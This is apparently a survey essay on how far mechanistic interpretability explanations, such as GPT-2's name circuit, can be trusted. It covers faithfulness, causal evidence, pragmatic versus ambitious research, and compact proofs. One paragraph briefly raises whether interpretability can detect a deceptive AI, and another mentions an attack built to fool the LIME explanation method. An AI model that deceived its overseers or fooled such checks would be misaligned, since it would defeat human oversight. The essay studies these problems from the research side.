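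Counterfactual explanations tell people what change to the input would have reversed a decision. They can mislead even if every statement in them is true. Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant mainly because of her sex. If she still wants a loan, she needs to hear about something she can change, such as her debt. An explanation that lists only what she can change is useful advice, but it is misleading if the bank presents it as the reason for the decision.

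### The same questions applied to circuits

Sullivan does not discuss circuits, but we can apply her questions to the 26-head name circuit. The circuit fails *map* because it does not reproduce most of GPT-2's errors. Those errors are rare, so it still agrees with GPT-2 about 98.8% of the time, which passes the relaxed rule with a threshold of 95%.

*Elimination* is harder to test. The 118 heads outside the circuit have about 3 × 10³⁵ subsets, and the usual faithfulness score measures the effect of removing only one, the full set. Removing all the heads together can miss those whose effects cancel out, and removing them one at a time can miss many small causes, as in network B.

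Even a circuit that passed for every subset might leave out a backup, as a one-part circuit for network C would. This omission is acceptable if we want to know what is enough to produce the behaviour, but serious if we want to switch the behaviour off.

How a circuit is presented also matters. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law stops working, but a reader who sees only a circuit diagram can't tell whether a missing component is idle, necessary but uninteresting, or unexamined.

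Sullivan suggests using several idealisations together when one fails, as chemists use incompatible models of the same molecule. For instance, an attack designed to fool LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions, did not work against SHAP, another such method. Researchers could likewise use the 26-head circuit to explain GPT-2's usual method and the larger 89-node circuit to explain its mistakes. Sullivan warns that this approach requires a rule for weighing the models when they conflict, and that several explanations at once can confuse people.

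### Are networks too complex for small explanations?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the field should get fewer resources because its basic assumption is probably wrong. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Large networks are complex systems, with countless weak, non-linear connections between their parts.
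2. Scientists usually understand such systems through high-level patterns. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules.
3. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and nobody is likely to compress its behaviour into a paragraph that a person can grasp. If we could, we might not have needed such a large model.
4. Compression loses unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

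They also cite disappointing results. A widely used method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same output after researchers randomised layers of the network. Researchers also spent months finding the components involved in one task in DeepMind's Chinchilla model, but these components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, had already answered the general worry about complexity. They say researchers need not study parameters one by one, because patterns can span many parameters and recur throughout a network. Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit contains about 50,000 parameters, but Chris Olah and his colleagues described its algorithm in a few sentences. Simple edge detectors combine into line detectors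 and early curve detectors, which combine into curve detectors. Olah and his colleagues then built a version with hand-set weights, and it responded to images much as the original did.

The working copy is good evidence for the description it was built from, since a seriously wrong description would probably not have produced one. But the circuit is in the early layers of a vision model, where the features are shapes that people already have words for. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists can invent the concepts they lack.

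The third premise is strongest against an explanation of the whole model. Reducing a terabyte to a kilobyte means compressing it by a factor of a billion, but a circuit has to explain only one behaviour. We may be able to explain briefly how a model chooses between two names even if nobody can explain everything else it does. Kästner and Crook can't rely entirely on this reply, because they want to understand how a system works as a whole, although not down to every parameter.

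As for the second premise, Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. A neuron's firing is a step in one mechanism and is itself produced by another, the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. An explanation that uses a direction spread over thousands of neurons can therefore be mechanistic. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and alters such patterns, as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Kästner and Crook count it as part of the field, so this part of the dispute is largely about what the term "mechanistic interpretability" covers.

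Whether a short, accurate description exists at any level is a factual matter. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that researchers can learn little from individual components. But self-repair can hide how much a removed layer contributed. Kästner and Crook think that networks can be decomposed to different degrees, and that researchers will find out how far only by trying.

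The fourth premise has better support, because the name circuit reproduces few of GPT-2's errors. But the 89-node circuit reproduces most of them, so a larger circuit can account for many of the unusual cases, at least in a small model on a narrow task.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that the field has achieved little. Its examples include the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design better state space models (a different kind of network), and causal abstraction, which improved methods for steering language models. These examples show that partial understanding can be useful, but not that an explanation can be both short and complete.

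### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for it, and judges its methods by how well they do on that task. Nanda and colleagues recommend first trying simple methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing more complicated ones only if these fail. They still allow curiosity-driven projects, but with a time limit and a proxy task as a check.

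The team's work on sparse autoencoders shows the appeal of this approach. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team could not have learned this from a score for how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity. By the pragmatic standard, an explanation can leave out many causes and still be good enough if it helps with the problem.

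Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI paper on weight-sparse transformers, represents the ambitious side, which wants to understand networks much more fully. He and his colleagues looked for circuits that are sufficient and contain nothing unnecessary. The small circuits they found are a partial answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, but the sparse models need a lot of compute, which fits the claim that complexity makes networks more capable.

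Full understanding might also offer guarantees that practical tests cannot. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that it could guarantee, for example, that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and asks what the pragmatic approach offers instead. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubts that such confidence is attainable, because networks can store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them, and the best tools for separating these features make errors. It recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. If this is right, full understanding is a worthwhile goal but out of reach, at least with current tools.

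Critics of the pragmatic approach doubt that success on a proxy task will carry over to the real problem. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, warns that a tool for putting a model's internal states into words can describe thoughts the model never had. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that fail on new kinds of data and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the proxy and fail elsewhere.

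A pragmatist can respond by adding rephrased questions and new data to the tests. This works for changes that researchers anticipate. For other changes, researchers need some reason to expect the method to keep working. Knowing the mechanism could give them a reason, but not a guarantee, because circuits found on one version of a task often fail on another.

### What an experiment entitles researchers to claim

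Several proposals from 2026 would make researchers state more exactly what they have shown. In February, Joshi and colleagues recommended sorting claims by the three levels of causal evidence that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. They use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

- **Association:** Activity in a layer predicts whether the model will refuse.
- **Intervention:** Changing that activity changes how often the model refuses the tested requests.
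- **Counterfactual:** The model complied with this particular request, but would have refused if its activity had been different in a specified way.

Circuit experiments usually provide evidence from interventions, which is too weak to show that a circuit is "the mechanism". Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable experiments.

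Counterfactual claims should be easier to test in a network than in most systems, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one component changed. They still have to decide what to hold fixed. Ablating GPT-2's name mover heads while the backup heads are free to change tests a different counterfactual from ablating them with the other heads held fixed.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) proposes that authors list the assumptions behind their causal claims, test at least one or explain what would count against it, and discuss what would follow if it were false. For the name circuit, these assumptions would include that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the margin measures the behaviour of interest. A high faithfulness score does not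 establish any of them.

Lin and Liu's evidence that authors neglect such assumptions is mixed. None of the ten papers they examined in detail had a section on them, but they chose the papers deliberately and only one person did the coding. They report the same result for 30 papers, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so they could not have found such a section in the main text. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and published a completeness test that their circuit failed, contrary to Lin and Liu's claim that they never engaged with the problem of parallel routes. The proposal is still reasonable, because a list of assumptions would have shown readers directly how that failed test limits the claim.

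In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine in more detail what different results leave open. The table summarises four of the steps they distinguish.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read a variable from a network's activity | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Changing a component changes the behaviour | The component is causally relevant | What it computes |
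| A change has the specific later effects that a hypothesis predicts | The component has the proposed role | How it works with other components |
| Changing components separately and together has the predicted effects | The components are organised as proposed | Whether the same organisation occurs elsewhere |

An experiment on mice illustrates the last step. Neurons on both sides of the brain become active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. Silencing one side alone would not have revealed that each could restore the other.

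By this standard, Wang and colleagues' tests of the S-inhibition signals support the view that the S-inhibition heads are causally relevant and play their proposed role, even though the circuit is incomplete.

### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations can both pass the available tests and still conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research groups that proposed incompatible mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. They suggest choosing between such explanations by their "explanatory virtues", which they think make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success with new observations and the ability to account for many observations together.

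They also want explanations to be hard to vary, so that researchers can't rescue them from every awkward result with a small change. They express this as a trade-off:

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it raises its score, which is its accuracy minus its complexity. Accuracy here means the log probability that E gives to the observations. If we measure both in bits, a change that adds 10 bits of complexity raises the score only if it makes the observations more than 1,024 times as probable.

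Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits highly for describing causes and making testable predictions. They rate circuits poorly for unification, because researchers tend to study each circuit separately, and for general laws, because few principles predict which circuits a network will contain. Induction heads are an exception, since networks reuse them for many tasks.

A preference for unified explanations could also mislead researchers, since a single circuit may only combine different mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' circuit for addition and box questions did.Simplicity could similarly lead them to choose the 26-head name circuit when they need the larger one to investigate GPT-2's errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has not settled how to measure simplicity.

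### Prediction, debugging and assurance

Williams and colleagues think we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it serves a particular purpose. This does not make the facts depend on the purpose. Any effect the word "bone" has on GPT-2's answer is the same for everyone, but only some people need an explanation that includes it. The table applies this distinction to the name circuit.

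| Purpose | What the explanation must do | How the 26-head circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the usual answer | Agree with the model on most prompts | Well, although always choosing the correct name does slightly better |
| Debug an error | Include the cause of that error | Poorly for most errors |
| Assure us that nothing important is missing | Rule out important causes among the omitted components | It fails, because tests show that components outside it matter |

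More experiments could settle whether a circuit omits a cause, whether it works on new prompts and how large a complete one would have to be, but not whether 98.8% agreement is enough. Much of the disagreement between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches is about which of these purposes deserves the effort, but whether assurance is achievable depends on the networks and the tools for studying them.

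Debugging often needs much less than a complete explanation. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could mistake an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook describe how researchers found neurons that responded to both images and text. With this finding, the researchers could explain the mistake and predict others like it without knowing what every other neuron did.

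An explanation that omits parts of a network can provide assurance only if there is a limit on how much those parts could matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, a method in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy on a specified set of inputs. Running the model on every input would give the exact accuracy, but that can take far too long. A good explanation allows a shorter proof with a minimum close to the true accuracy, while one that misses important structure gives a weaker guarantee or needs a longer proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models. Even a successful proof would cover only accuracy on the specified inputs, so it could not rule out a dangerous failure on others.
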